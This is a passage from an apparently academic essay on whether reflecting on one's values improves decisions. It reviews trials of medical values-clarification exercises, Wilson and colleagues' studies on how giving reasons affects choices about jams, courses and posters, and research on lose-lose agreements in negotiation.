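A structured exercise might help people who forget some of their values and misjudge the weights of others. Medicine has the most evidence on this. *Values clarification* exercises are meant to help patients work out what matters to them before they choose a treatment or a test. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises. The control groups did no explicit exercise, though many got information about the options or encouragement to think about what mattered to them.

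The reviewers could pool results for two outcomes, and both appear to show a real but small benefit. *Values congruence* is whether people's choices match the values they have stated. In 11 trials, the exercises reduced the share of mismatched choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). *Decisional conflict* is a questionnaire score for how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported and unclear about their values people feel. It fell by 0.2 standard deviations in 14 trials, though the size of the effect varied a good deal between them.

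In *decision analysis*, a patient states how much each attribute matters to her, and a model calculates how well each option fits. This is close to reweighting, and it improved values congruence more than the other kinds of exercise did. In a set of experiments from 2020, people imagined having colon cancer and chose between two surgeries. Decision analysis and dividing up a budget of points both made their choices fit their stated values better. Rating scales alone, or lists of pros and cons, reduced decisional conflict, so people felt surer, but didn't improve the fit.

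The review by Witteman and colleagues doesn't compare finding weights with finding new options or more specific values, so it doesn't show that reweighting works better than refinement. Witteman and colleagues also point out that decision analysis resembles the test used to judge it. The model shows a patient which option fits her ratings, and researchers then check whether she chose an option that fits her values. Many exercises also use a fixed list of attributes, so a patient can't add one that she has just realised matters to her.

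Open discussion leaves more room for that kind of discovery, but its results are mixed. In a trial with 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding, it reduced the use of a more invasive treatment, raised satisfaction and lowered costs, while information alone did not change their choices. In another trial, with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress and had no effect on decisional conflict. Witteman and colleagues found no strong results for open discussion overall.

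Values congruence has a deeper problem as a measure of success, because the exercise can change the values that people state. Several trials on cancer screening compared rating and ranking with *discrete-choice* exercises, in which people choose repeatedly between made-up options. The two methods produced different patterns in what people considered most important, but neither changed whether they intended to be screened. So the same rise in congruence could come from people choosing better or from people describing their values differently. This is a milder form of the difficulty with judging an altered value by the agent's later standards.

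An ideal agent with one correct set of weights would give the same answer to both methods. People who give different answers may have correct weights that the methods measure badly. Or they may find a range of weights acceptable, as Levi thought, with each method picking out a different part of that range. These trials can't distinguish between the two explanations. Regret might be a better test than congruence, since people can report it long after the exercise. In one trial, an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

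Another reason to be cautious about the pooled results is that only 22 of the 43 trials clearly involved decisions people were really facing, and fairly uniform groups making hypothetical choices had a large influence on the main findings.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Some kinds of reflection seem to do harm. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Students who had first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than the other students did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations with the experts' rankings as 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't.

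In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some gave reasons for their preferences, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes made the courses look more alike.

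The jam study has some weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before they explained their reactions, so they may have had trouble remembering which was which. The MIT Press Reader mentions that students in an early version who wrote their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but only five students did this. A more important weakness is that the study uses agreement with experts as its standard, though people don't have to like the same jams as experts.

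In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) judged choices by how satisfied people later were with them. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as one of a cat on a rope. Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Every woman then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

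Of the 21 women who gave no reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. An experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone about three and a half weeks later. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about half a standard deviation on a combined measure of whether they had kept and hung the poster, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. At the time of choosing, they had liked their posters as much as the other women liked theirs.

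Wilson and colleagues explain this as temporary reweighting. People tend to give reasons that are easy to put into words, and it is easier to say that a cat is funny than to say what is good about a Monet. The features they mention get more weight in their choice for a while. At home, they return to their usual way of judging posters.

The same thing could happen to the agent deciding whether to tell its friend a hard truth. Suppose its settled weight on honesty is 0.7, so it should tell the friend. When it writes down its reasons, it finds the friend's hurt feelings much easier to describe than the value of honesty. Its weight on honesty drops to 0.4, and it stays silent. A month later the weight is back at 0.7, and by that standard the agent lost 2 points by staying silent.

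The explanation fits the results, but the study is small and doesn't establish it. Women who gave reasons and still took a painting also seemed less satisfied than women who took one without giving reasons, so the change of poster may not fully explain the lower satisfaction. This comparison is weak because the women sorted themselves into these groups by their choices. People also differ in how they react to giving reasons. In earlier work that Wilson and colleagues describe, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot.

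Some psychologists drew a much stronger conclusion, that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking. In one early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers failed to replicate this. In a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option on average, and distraction did not help. In some studies, researchers had also decided for the participants what "best" meant, for example by counting cupholders as much as fuel economy. When researchers asked people how important each attribute was to them, most chose the option that was best by their own ratings, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered immediately.

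The poster study is a real-life parallel to the case in which a passing mood distorts an agent's later ratings, and not an argument against thinking about one's values. An ideal agent that foresaw the distortion could correct for it, but the women had no way of knowing about it, even from their own high ratings.

### Negotiators who want the same thing

When two people negotiate, the most striking failures have little to do with self-knowledge. In 1996 the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed negotiation experiments in which both sides wanted the same outcome on at least one issue. Many pairs nevertheless agreed on a different outcome. Thompson and Hrebec called these *lose-lose agreements*, since another available outcome would have been better for both sides.

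In a made-up example, an employer and a new recruit are negotiating a start date. Starting in June is worth 10 points to each of them, starting in July is worth 5, and starting in August is worth 0. Each assumes that the other wants August, so they compromise on July and both lose 5 points. They may both be pleased with the compromise. Each is sure of her own values, and the loss comes from being wrong about the other's.

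Refining the options from months to weeks would not help this pair much, because they could still settle on a midpoint between June and August, only more precisely. They would do better to ask each other, although the baker's case shows why a negotiator may hesitate to answer honestly.

Two ideal agents in London and Mohseni's bargaining theorem could never agree on July, because they have common knowledge of each other's payoffs and Nash's rule never selects an outcome when another would be better for both. The experiments suggest that real negotiators often miss part of what they could gain, even when getting it requires no trade-off and no new option. The results therefore don't test whether refining enlarges what two parties could gain.
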